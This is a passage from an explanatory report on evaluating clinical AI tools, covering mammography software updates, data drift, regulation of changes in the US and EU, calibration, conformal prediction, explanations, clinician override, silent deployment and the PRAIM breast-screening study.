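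A useful bridging study for a tool like Transpara would concentrate on exams whose scores cross the cut-off between versions, because those exams get a different number of readers. Radiologists could read a mix of these and ordinary exams, with the scores and marks from one version or the other assigned at random. That would show whether the new marks help them find the 23 interval cancers that rose to a score of 10, and whether losing the top score matters for the 24 that fell. The loss may matter little for many of those 24, since both radiologists had called 20 of the exams normal. But readers in an experiment know that cancer is unusually common in the images, so they may behave differently than they would in a clinic.

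### When the data change

Keeping version 1.7 for ever wouldn't preserve the evidence either, because patients, equipment and treatment would still change. Data drift takes three forms.

A model's inputs can change while the disease stays the same. In Scotland, new software on the mammography machines roughly tripled the program's recall rate.

The disease can become more or less common. If a screening programme closes for several months, as many did in 2020, more of the women who come when it reopens will have cancer. An AI tool that recognizes tumours as well as before will then give more top scores, and any estimate it gives of the chance of cancer will be too low.

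The relation between the inputs and the outcome can also change. Suppose a model was trained early in the Covid-19 pandemic to use patients' age and oxygen level to estimate their risk of death. Once hospitals had better treatments and most patients had been vaccinated, the same age and oxygen level meant a lower risk. The model would overestimate the risk even if every input looked normal, so checking the inputs alone would not reveal the problem.

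With an opaque model, staff may also monitor the wrong properties of the images. A hospital that monitored brightness might miss a change in sharpness that strongly affected the model's output, and might raise alarms about changes in brightness that did not affect it.

### When success changes the data

A tool that works can change the records that people later use to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients on a ward, 30 of whom would deteriorate under usual care. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 15 of those cases. The records show that only 15 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so the share of correct alarms seems to have fallen from 30% to 15%. A manager who didn't account for the treatment might conclude that the model was failing and switch it off.

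Retraining the model on those records could do more harm. The new version would learn that patients like these are fairly safe and give them lower scores, so doctors would stop giving them early treatment. The pneumonia project had the same problem with asthma patients, except that here the model's own success created the misleading pattern.

In screening, feedback can also make a tool look better than it is. If the only reader of a low-scoring exam misses a cancer, the score counts as correct until the cancer causes symptoms. If a developer retrained the program on images labelled this way, the training data would include some of the cancers it had missed, labelled as healthy.

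Waiting for interval cancers to appear corrects many of these labels. A hospital could also give a second reading to a random sample of low-scoring exams, but cancers are so rare among them that the hospital would learn slowly. In the Norwegian study, version 1.7 gave 80,136 exams a score of 1 to 7, and 93 of the women with those scores had a cancer found at screening or within two years. A random 5% of these exams would include about five of the cancers, and a second radiologist might not see them all.

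### How long it takes to notice more interval cancers

Suppose a national programme installs an update and wants to know whether interval cancers have become more common. The rate before the update is 1.55 per 1,000, as in MASAI's AI group, and the programme wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise, to 1.86 per 1,000. The number of women it needs in each period is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

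where p₁ is 0.00155 and p₂ is 0.00186. The 7.85 comes from the 80% chance of success and the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The answer is about 280,000 women before the update and 280,000 after it, which would produce roughly 430 and 520 interval cancers.

About 250,000 women a year take part in Norway's programme, according to Larsen and colleagues. The table compares how long the whole programme and a unit that screens 8,000 women a year would each take to screen enough women.

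| Rise in interval cancers | Women needed in each period | Norway's programme | One unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 280,000 | 13 months | 35 years |
| 50% | 51,000 | 11 weeks | 6 years |
| 100% | 15,000 | 3 weeks | 2 years |

Everyone then has to wait two more years for the interval cancers to appear. Norway would learn of a 20% rise a little over three years after the update, by which time the maker might have replaced that version. If the programme looked only for a rise, it would need fewer women, about 220,000 in each period, but this would save less than three months.

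Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that the update was responsible, because this is a before-and-after comparison, like the Polish study of colonoscopists' skills. A programme could avoid this by randomly choosing which days to use the old version and which to use the new one, but it would need just as many women.

### Faster signals

The quickest check is again to count how many exams the program flags. About 3,800 exams in each period are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share that score 10. But the share can rise for harmless reasons, such as more older women attending, and it can stay the same while the program flags the wrong women. Among the Norwegian interval cancers, the share changed by only half a percentage point even though nearly a quarter of the women crossed the cut-off.

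Cancers found at screening take weeks to confirm. To detect a 20% fall from MASAI's detection rate of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, a screening programme would need about 55,000 women in each period. Such a fall might mean that the AI had got worse, or only that fewer women had cancer. A rise wouldn't necessarily mean improvement, because it may include overdiagnosis.

Hospitals could also check what share of the cancers they find had a score of 10. But that share would go up if low scores made radiologists less careful, because they would miss more of the cancers with low scores.

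A fixed collection of old exams with known outcomes avoids the wait, because the interval cancers in it have already appeared. The Norwegian study used this approach, and a health service could repeat it before every update. But a fixed collection can only test a change in the software. The Norwegian images came from one brand of machine and are now at least eight years old, so the program could do well on them and badly on this year's images. Developers may also tune the program to the exams in the collection if they know which ones they are.

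The fast checks are therefore better at detecting sudden faults than at showing that patients are still as safe as they were in the trial. A programme that relied on them alone could miss a gradual rise in interval cancers.

### American rules on updates

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

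FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the FDA's 2025 reissue keeps:

- **Description of modifications:** a short list of specific changes, including whether the software will make them automatically and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain sites
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and tell users about the update
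- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

For example, a company could plan to retrain a mammography program for a new brand of machine. It might commit to releasing the new version only if that version flagged at least 88% of cancers in test images from several hospitals while giving the top score to no more than 10% of exams. If it flagged 86%, the company couldn't lower the standard and release it under the plan. The FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally make the device illegal to sell.

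The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's list of suitable changes includes retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from other machines, and adapting the tool to a particular group of patients. A new architecture like that of Transpara 2.1 isn't on the list, though the list isn't meant to be complete. The guidance isn't binding, so companies can propose other approaches that satisfy the law.

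One rule partly limits the gradual decline described earlier. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older product has a change control plan, the company must compare the new product with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. But a changed version can itself become the standard of comparison once the FDA clears it in a later application.

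A plan like this can show a regulator that the changed device remains safe and effective, but it doesn't establish that the result of a particular trial still applies. The criteria in the mammography example concern accuracy on stored images, so a new version could meet all of them without anyone learning how it affects interval cancers. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe each change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. If the trial report named the version tested, a hospital can at least tell from the labelling that the product has changed since the trial.

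### European rules on updates

Under the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation, an independent organization called a notified body assesses most medical AI before it goes on sale and must approve later changes that could affect its safety or performance. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most medical AI. MDCG (2025), a set of questions and answers endorsed by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and Artificial Intelligence Board, explains how the two laws fit together but is not legally binding.

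Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change isn't substantial if the manufacturer specified it in advance and the notified body examined it in the original assessment. According to the MDCG, such a change doesn't count as a change to the certified device under the Medical Devices Regulation either. This resembles the American plan, but the MDCG discusses it for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, whereas the FDA's guidance explicitly includes manual updates. In 2025 the European Commission had not yet issued guidelines on what makes a modification substantial. The MDCG expected its future guidance on change plans to draw on ongoing international work.

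The MDCG said these duties would begin for medical devices on 2 August 2027. An amending law has since postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to August 2028 at the latest, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

A stricter rule applies to devices still sold under certificates issued before the Medical Devices Regulation applied. Those certificates remain valid only if the design and intended purpose don't change significantly (MDCG, 2023). *MDCG 2020-3*, by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, lists a changed algorithm among the significant changes, so a manufacturer that made one would need full certification under the new regulation. The rule keeps the product close to any version researchers tested, but it also gives the manufacturer a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would help the software work with newer scanners.

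Both laws require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. The AI Act will also require hospitals to monitor how a high-risk system operates and, where relevant, to inform the manufacturer. A unit that screens 8,000 women a year could report a sudden jump in scores within days. But to help detect a 20% rise in interval cancers, it would have to pool its results with those of many other units and record which version of the software scored each exam.

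## What does an average benefit say about one output for one patient?

Pooled results from many hospitals can show whether a tool still works on average, but a doctor has to decide about one patient at a time. That decision can involve three different claims:

- Adopting the tool improves outcomes on average.
- This output is probably correct.
- Acting on this output is best for this patient.

A randomized trial directly supports only a claim about average outcomes. A doctor judging whether one output is probably correct needs to know how often similar outputs have been correct. Deciding what is best for the patient also requires knowing how the action would affect her and what she wants.

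The Taiwanese ECG trial shows how little an average can reveal about individuals. About 43 of every 1,000 patients died without the alerts and 36 with them. The alerts might have saved seven patients per 1,000 and harmed nobody, or saved 20 and led to treatment that killed 13 others. The death counts can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each patient was in only one group and nobody could see what would have happened to the same person in the other. We think the second is unlikely because of what we know about intensive care.

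### One in nineteen

An output can also be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. In the Norwegian study by Larsen and colleagues, version 1.7 of Transpara gave 11,963 exams a score of 10, and radiologists had found cancer at screening in 642 of them, or about 1 in 19. Including the 90 interval cancers raises this to about 1 in 16. Anyone who took a score of 10 to mean "this woman has cancer" would therefore usually be wrong.

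Whether to act on odds like these depends on the action. If p is the chance of cancer, acting is worthwhile when

p × (benefit if she has cancer) > (1 − p) × (harm if she doesn't)

When the chance is 1 in 19, the benefit has to be more than 18 times the harm. A second reading easily meets that threshold because it takes a radiologist about a minute, but surgery based on the score alone would not.

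The 1 in 19 figure may not apply to a particular woman, though. The Norwegian programme invites women aged 50 to 69, and the study left out exams where radiologists recalled a woman because she had reported symptoms, so the figure is no guide to how worried a woman with a lump should be.

A doctor who knows more about the patient can adjust the figure using odds. Among the exams that scored 10, the odds of cancer being found at screening were 642 to 11,321, or about 1 to 18. To account for a clue, the doctor multiplies these odds by how many times more common the clue is in women with cancer than in women without cancer. The multipliers below are invented.

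| What else the doctor knows | Multiplier | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 in 19 |
| She is only 50 | 0.7 | 1 in 26 |
| She has noticed a new lump | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| The suspicious spot looked the same four years ago | 0.2 | 1 in 89 |

Adjusting the estimate for a clue works only if the score doesn't already reflect that clue. Version 1.7 doesn't receive a woman's age, but it may respond to breast tissue that changes with age. A doctor who lowers the estimate because the patient is 50 could be counting her age twice, and this is hard to check when the model is opaque.

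One real clue in the Norwegian data is whether the radiologists recalled the woman. They had read the exams years earlier, without seeing any AI score. The table comes from adding and subtracting the study's counts.

| Score | Cancer found among women recalled | Interval cancers among women not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 32 of 1,291 (2.5%) | at most 61 of 78,845 (0.08%) |
| 8 or 9 | 63 of 1,101 (5.7%) | at most 49 of 24,536 (0.2%) |
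| 10 | 642 of 1,416 (45%) | at most 90 of 10,547 (0.9%) |

A woman with a score of 10 can therefore have a chance of cancer of nearly one in two or less than one in 100. Only 17 of the 12,286 women with a score of 4 had cancer found at screening or in the next two years, about 1 in 720. But of the 195 of these women whom radiologists recalled, eight had cancer, or 1 in 24. That rate is not far from the one for a score of 10 with nothing else known.

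### Which group does she belong to?

A woman belongs to many groups at once, such as women who score 10, women aged 52, and women with dense breasts. Each group has its own rate of cancer, and the data don't determine which rate applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but narrowness and reliability conflict, because narrower groups have fewer cancers from which to estimate a rate. The narrowest possible group contains only the patient, and its cancer rate is either 0% or 100%, but nobody knows which.

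Both this problem and the generality problem that reliabilists face are worse for an opaque model, because doctors don't know which differences between women affect the score.

### Calibration

Several statistical methods are meant to make a single output more informative. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to have the disease.

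A health service could attach a probability of cancer to each Transpara exam score, although the score itself is not a probability. It would run the program on many exams with known outcomes, calculate the share with cancer at each score, and check those shares on new exams. In the Norwegian data, the share was 0.14% at a score of 4, 0.6% at 9 and 6.1% at 10, counting cancers found at screening or within two years. The service would have to repeat this after an update. With version 2.1, only 7 of 11,173 women who scored 4 had cancer, about 0.06%.

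A calibrated model's risk estimate is correct on average across the patients who receive it, provided that new patients resemble the old ones, but those patients' individual risks can differ. Half the women rated at 6.1% could have a risk of 1% and the other half 11.2%. A model that ignored the images and assigned every woman a risk of 0.8%, the overall rate in the Norwegian data, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which women are at higher risk.

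### Abstention

A model can also abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of answering. Developers choose a measure of the model's confidence, then use cases with known answers to find a cut-off at which the model makes few enough mistakes on the cases it answers.

Suppose Transpara cleared every exam that scored 1 to 7 and left the rest to radiologists. In the Norwegian data, it would have cleared 68% of exams, and 93 of the 80,136 women it cleared would have had cancer, or 1 in 860. Its clearances would have been right 99.9% of the time, but clearing every woman in the study would have been right 99.2% of the time.

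Abstention can at most provide a low average error rate among the cases where the model gives an answer, and only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. It can't protect the 93 women, because the program's confidence was as high for them as for the other women it cleared.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. Suppose a model gives each image a probability of "cancer" and of "no cancer", and the developers want the sets to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

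1. They take 999 images with known diagnoses that they didn't use in training.
2. For each image, they subtract the probability the model gave to the correct answer from 1. A confident correct answer gets a number near 0, and a confident mistake gets one near 1.
3. They sort the 999 numbers and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, they include every answer whose number would be 0.7 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

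If the model gives a new patient a 10% chance of cancer, her set contains only "no cancer". If it gives her 40%, the set contains both answers, so the model has in effect abstained.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, the number for her correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works. It applies to opaque models and even to bad ones, though a bad model will often give sets that contain every answer.

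The standard guarantee applies to the average over cases, not to each patient. Since 99.2% of the Norwegian exams had no cancer, a program that gave every woman a set containing only "no cancer" would meet a 99% guarantee and miss every cancer.

Developers can avoid that by calculating a separate threshold from women known to have cancer, so that at least 90% of women with cancer have "cancer" in their set. This is still an average across those women. If a quarter of the cancers are in dense breasts, the sets could include "cancer" for only 75% of that quarter and 95% of the rest. The developers could set a threshold for dense breasts too, but they would need enough cancers in that group, which brings back the reference class problem. Statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee 90% for every possible patient without making further assumptions about the data or producing sets too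 large to be useful.

### Do explanations close the gap?

A doctor might judge a single output better after seeing why the model produced it. Most tools that offer explanations, such as heat maps, generate them with a separate method applied to the finished model.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, warn that explanations of an opaque model's output may not show how the model actually produced it. Developers typically fit a simpler algorithm to the model's outputs and present that as the explanation. The paper argues that this gives users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Changing a few pixels can also change the explanation completely.

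In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current explanation methods a "false hope" for health care. They raised a different objection, that even an accurate account of how a model reached its output doesn't show that anyone should accept the output. For instance, a heat map centred on a breast mass is compatible with both cancer and a harmless cyst.

Heat maps can be persuasive even when the model has learned nothing. In a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, warns that doctors are especially likely to trust a map that fits their clinical intuition.

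Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to these criticisms in the Hastings Center Report article *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They accept that the explanations are only approximations, but argue that approximations can be useful. An explanation may help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed. Doctors also rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

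Their best evidence is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the model's output. The radiologists with heat maps were more likely both to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. So an explanation can help with single cases. The comparison with human experts is less convincing, because a colleague who is unsure often hesitates or hedges.

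### Experiments with wrong advice

Recent experiments suggest that explanations often make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose the right drug for patients in written cases. The students had advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, but only some of them saw its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

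The students still gained 3.3 points on average, because the advice was usually right. On these figures, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the model was right more than 44% of the time, so a trial could easily find a benefit from explanations even if they made the model's mistakes harder to resist. Another version of the paper by Khanna and colleagues gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

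Telling students how confident the model was didn't help. When the model's advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points if the advice gave percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, and by 3.1 points if it named a single drug.

In a smaller trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

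Qualified doctors may be harder to mislead. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 study of skin disease in which primary care doctors coped well with wrong AI advice and did best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation. Members of the public did much worse. Digital Health Insights reports that wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6% when they saw only the answer and by 21.1% when a language model explained it. One of the researchers suggested that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas other people use the explanation to form their opinion.

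That resistance isn't universal. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed it was important for AI to explain its diagnoses. Yet half the participants trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used a more realistic setting, a simulated ward with a mannequin and a member of the research team playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care physicians treated six patients with sepsis and saw AI advice on drug and fluid doses. The researchers had made up this advice, and it was dangerous for two of the six patients. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones.

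The physicians don't seem to have relied on the explanations to recognize dangerous advice. Eye-tracking data from 19 physicians showed that they looked more at the AI screen when the advice was dangerous, but not more at the explanations. But every physician had explanations available, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without them.

Together, these experiments give a hospital little reason to expect that adding explanations will help its doctors catch a tool's mistakes. The heat maps in Senoner's study did help, so a particular explanation might work, but the hospital would need to see it tested.

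### When may a clinician overrule the tool?

A doctor has good reason to overrule a tool with a proven average benefit when she knows something relevant that the tool didn't take into account. The psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example was a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, when we know he has just broken his leg. Similarly, a doctor has good reason to overrule a program that analyzes only the mammogram when she knows that the patient has a new lump, the image is blurred, or nobody has tested the program on that scanner. The patient's wishes can also be decisive, since a correct warning may not justify treatment she doesn't want.

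A feeling that the output looks wrong is a weaker reason to override it, because doctors can too easily believe that a patient is an exception. In the simulated ward, a third of the recommendations were dangerous. Suppose only 5% were, and physicians stopped the same shares of dangerous and safe advice as they did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 42 dangerous ones and 276 safe ones. Overriding on this basis would be worthwhile if a dangerous dose does at least seven times as much harm as losing a piece of safe advice, which is plausible in intensive care but not everywhere.

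Festor and colleagues describe a further difficulty, the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A tool can improve on doctors' decisions only by sometimes disagreeing with them, and a doctor who can't see its reasons may be unable to tell a better recommendation from a mistake. If she rejects every surprising recommendation, her patients lose most of the benefit the tool could add.

The benefit measured in a trial already reflects how often its clinicians overruled the tool, so overruling doesn't automatically reduce that benefit. In MASAI, radiologists overruled most of the highest-risk alarms. But suppose a tool prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients when doctors follow 80% of its alerts. If doctors elsewhere follow only 40%, and choose which to follow no better than at random, the benefit falls to about 5 deaths prevented per 1,000, but it may fall very little if they reject mainly false alerts.

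In the Norwegian breast screening data, if radiologists had never recalled a woman with a score of 1 to 7, they would have avoided 1,259 of their 3,071 false alarms but missed 32 of the 737 cancers they found. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that would be worthwhile. The 32 cancers also show that radiologists' judgement adds something to the score, at least when they form it independently. This is a good reason for doctors to record their own opinion before they see the tool's score. Doing so also makes automation bias less likely.

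### What can a patient be told?

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, patients need a plain-language explanation of what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options. They should also know which part is the algorithm's estimate and which is the doctor's recommendation.

A doctor could honestly tell a woman with a score of 10 that screening found cancer in about 1 in 19 women with that score in a large Norwegian study, and that a second radiologist will therefore read her images. The doctor shouldn't say that her own risk is 5%, as though the program had measured it. The doctor could tell a woman with a score of 4 that cancer is rare at that score, that a radiologist has also read her images, and that she should see a doctor about any new lump whatever her score.

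If either woman asks what the program detected, the doctor can show her any spots it marked but can't say why they led to that score. The doctor also can't promise that the program has helped her, because a trial can show that women benefit on average without showing which of them did.

### Laboratory tests and drugs have the same gap

Doctors face this gap between average and individual results with treatments and tests that involve no AI. If a drug prevents two heart attacks among every 100 people who take it for five years, a patient who takes it and stays well will never know whether she was one of the two it helped. Laboratories commonly set the normal range for a blood test to cover 95% of healthy people, so about 1 in 20 healthy people gets an abnormal result.

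Babic and colleagues point out that many doctors prescribe a drug without knowing the details of its trials, because they trust the regulator and other experts who have examined it. They think a well-tested AI tool could earn trust in the same way, and would put more weight on clinical trials than on explanations. They make an exception for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where fairness may require a model people can understand, even if it is less accurate.

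Opacity therefore does not cause the gap between averages and individuals. A doctor could see exactly how the readable pneumonia model calculated a 10% risk of death, but that figure would still be for a group of similar patients.

Understanding how a test works does help doctors recognize results they shouldn't trust. For example, red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, so if they burst in the sample tube, the potassium reading will be too high. A doctor who sees a dangerously high reading in a patient who seems well knows to ask about the sample and repeat the test. The researchers who tested Transpara on an artificial breast could not explain why its scores varied, and a radiologist surprised by a score has even less information to explain it.

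## Can a clinical AI tool be justified without a randomized trial?

Hospitals already use many AI tools that nobody has tested in a randomized trial. Other evidence can justify some of them, depending on what people claim they do. Running a model on live data can show that it is accurate. To show that patients benefit, researchers need either a fair comparison between groups or good evidence that the tool leads patients to a treatment that works.

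### Why so few tools have trials

Large trials are expensive and slow. PRISM, the American mammography trial, has a budget of $16 million. MASAI's interval cancer results came so late that clinics could already buy a newer version of the software.

Companies also have little to gain from a trial that might fail. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue that start-up investors care more about authorization than about evidence of benefit, and that insurers cover authorized devices whether or not anyone has shown that they improve outcomes.

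Regulators seldom insist on a randomized trial. In the United States, a company can take one of three routes:

- **510(k) clearance:** Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale is enough.
- **De Novo authorization:** For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective.
- **Premarket approval:** For the riskiest devices, the company must provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

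Nearly all AI devices (97.1%, according to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*) take the 510(k) route, which relies on equivalence to an older device. That device may itself have had little clinical testing, so a long chain of equivalent products can rest on weak evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics* warns against reading authorization as proof of clinical benefit, because authorization often depends on how well the software performs or on its equivalence to an older device.

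In the European Union, manufacturers must submit a clinical evaluation. Under 2020 guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, they should show that the software's output is associated with the disease, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the output is accurate in the intended patients. They can often do this with stored data. The AI Act will add duties on training data, accuracy and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it doesn't require a randomized trial either. The EU has postponed these duties to August 2028 at the latest.

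### How many authorized devices have trial evidence?

Medical Xpress (2024) describes a review of 521 US authorizations, which found randomized trials for 22 (4%) and no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices and found reports of clinical performance studies for only about half. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, just 2% of those studies were randomized trials.

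Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 devices authorized by December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial, and many of those trials weren't randomized. Only three devices had a trial whose primary endpoint was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

That is probably an undercount, because the researchers looked for trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries. Companies prepare those summaries when they apply for clearance, so the search could easily have missed trials that began later. But the other reviews also suggest that well over 90% of authorized devices have no randomized trial behind them.

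The evidence for products sold in Europe also has gaps. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 eye-imaging products on sale in Europe, Australia and America. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and only 38% of the studies on the other 29 were independent of the manufacturer.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to run outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after authorization. A trial with 2,000 patients would still be too small to reliably detect a drop in deaths like the one in the Taiwanese ECG trial.

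### How silent deployment works

Silent deployment, also called shadow mode, means running a tool on live clinical data while hiding its outputs from those who treat the patients. A careful silent trial goes roughly like this:

1. Developers fix the software version and the cut-off, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.
2. Engineers connect the tool to the hospital's live images or records, with all their delays and gaps.
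3. The tool scores each new patient, and the scores go into a file that clinicians can't see.
4. Researchers record missing inputs, crashes, processing time and the number of alerts the tool would have sent.
5. Once the patients' diagnoses are known, researchers compare them with the scores, overall and in subgroups such as each sex or type of scanner.
6. If the tool does badly, developers correct it and test it again on new patients.

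*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of 1,052 admissions without showing its predictions to clinicians.

Testing a model on live data can reveal faults that tests on past records miss. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than in tests on past records. One likely reason is that some information in the hospital's data warehouse wasn't available when the models had to make a prediction.

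Hiding the scores also stops them from affecting patients' treatment and, through it, the records used to judge the tool. But it means nobody follows up a patient flagged only by the tool. If the tool marks a cancer that radiologists missed, the patient has no biopsy, and the mark counts as a false alarm unless the cancer appears later.

A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would notice the alerts, believe them or act on them, or whether patients would do better as a result. In the GPT-4 trial, for example, physicians gained little from a model that outscored them.

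### The model that flagged every kidney

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor drainage. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants will need surgery and which will recover without it. Its AUC was 0.90 in the original test, which used 20% of the stored images.

The silent trial began at a Toronto children's hospital in August 2020. The model's AUC on 523 new kidney images was 0.50, no better than guessing. It flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity zero.

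The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The original images were also JPEG files, while the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the model again, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

The researchers retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.91. A doctor would hardly notice the difference between the two file formats, but a hospital that had skipped the silent trial might have sent every infant for more tests.

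The subgroup results are less convincing. Kwong and colleagues consider the model safe because its sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup they checked. But the second trial had only six images of obstructed kidneys from girls and one from a patient with both kidneys affected, and a sensitivity of 100% on one image is almost no evidence of how well the model works for such patients.

Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported the usual accuracy measures, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what clinicians found in the patients. There are still no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), though an international project called CANAIRI is preparing some. Alex John London,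 who defended opaque models provided they are thoroughly tested, co-wrote the project's paper on local testing, *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025).

### PRAIM: half a million women and no randomization

The largest study of AI in breast screening, Germany's PRAIM, let radiologists decide when to use the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The study covered 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, and the analysis included all but 1,276 of them. The 119 radiologists worked at 12 sites with mammography machines from five manufacturers, so conditions varied far more than in MASAI.

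Two radiologists read every mammogram. The software, made by Vara, labelled more than half of the exams "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist using the software judged one of these exams to be normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to take a second look.

An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted the report through Vara's viewer, and to the control group if neither did. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

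### How the radiologists' choices could bias PRAIM

Radiologists could see the "normal" labels in their list of exams before choosing which viewer to use. Some read the normal exams in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. This left the control group with more of the suspicious exams, and therefore more cancers to find.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the comparison. Suppose the AI has no effect, and one pair of radiologists uses it for 80% of the exams labelled normal but only 40% of the others.

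| | Exams read with AI | Cancers found | Exams read without AI | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled normal | 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Not labelled normal | 4,000 | 48 | 6,000 | 72 |
| Total | 12,000 | 48 (4 per 1,000) | 8,000 | 72 (9 per 1,000) |

The useless tool seems to cut detection by more than half. Eisemann and colleagues addressed this with overlap weighting, which weights each exam by the chance that the same radiologists would have read a similar exam with AI rather than without, or the reverse. A normal exam counts as 0.2 of an exam if it was read with AI and 0.8 if it was read without. For the other exams, the weights are 0.6 with AI and 0.4 without. Each group then has the equivalent of 1,600 normal exams, 2,400 others and 28.8 cancers, so the detection rate is 7.2 per 1,000 in both.

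In the real study, the weights depended on the exam's label and on which radiologists read it, and weighting changed the results a great deal. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of only 8%. The recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group before adjustment and 2.5% lower after it. The labels can't explain that reversal, because the AI group had more normal exams and so should have had fewer recalls before adjustment. The radiologists who used AI most often probably recalled more women even without it.

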